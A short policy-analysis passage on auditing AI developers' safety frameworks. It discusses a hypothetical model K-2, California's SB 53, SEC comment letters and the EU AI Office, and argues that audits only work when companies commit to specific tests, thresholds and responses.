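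Even a competent and independent auditor may check only paperwork. If K-2's maker had promised only to test "at appropriate intervals", an Illinois auditor could find records of two tests and a meeting, conclude that the company had complied, and never learn whether K-2 was safe. The public summary might then make an empty promise look more trustworthy. If the framework named a test, a threshold and a response, the auditor could repeat the test and check whether the company had done what it promised.

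Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". In their view, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and on government bodies to verify the claims. Verification depends on detailed frameworks, but audits also give a company's lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises, because someone is more likely to catch a broken one. Requiring audits without a minimum level of detail could therefore leave auditors with fewer specific claims to check.

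Regulators can do some checking without access to a model. The SEC's comment letters show that officials can challenge a vague sentence by asking what it means. In Europe, the AI Office could compare a developer's public summary with the unredacted Model Report it holds. An official making that comparison could spot a missing result in an afternoon, whereas a team that repeated only the published tests would miss it.
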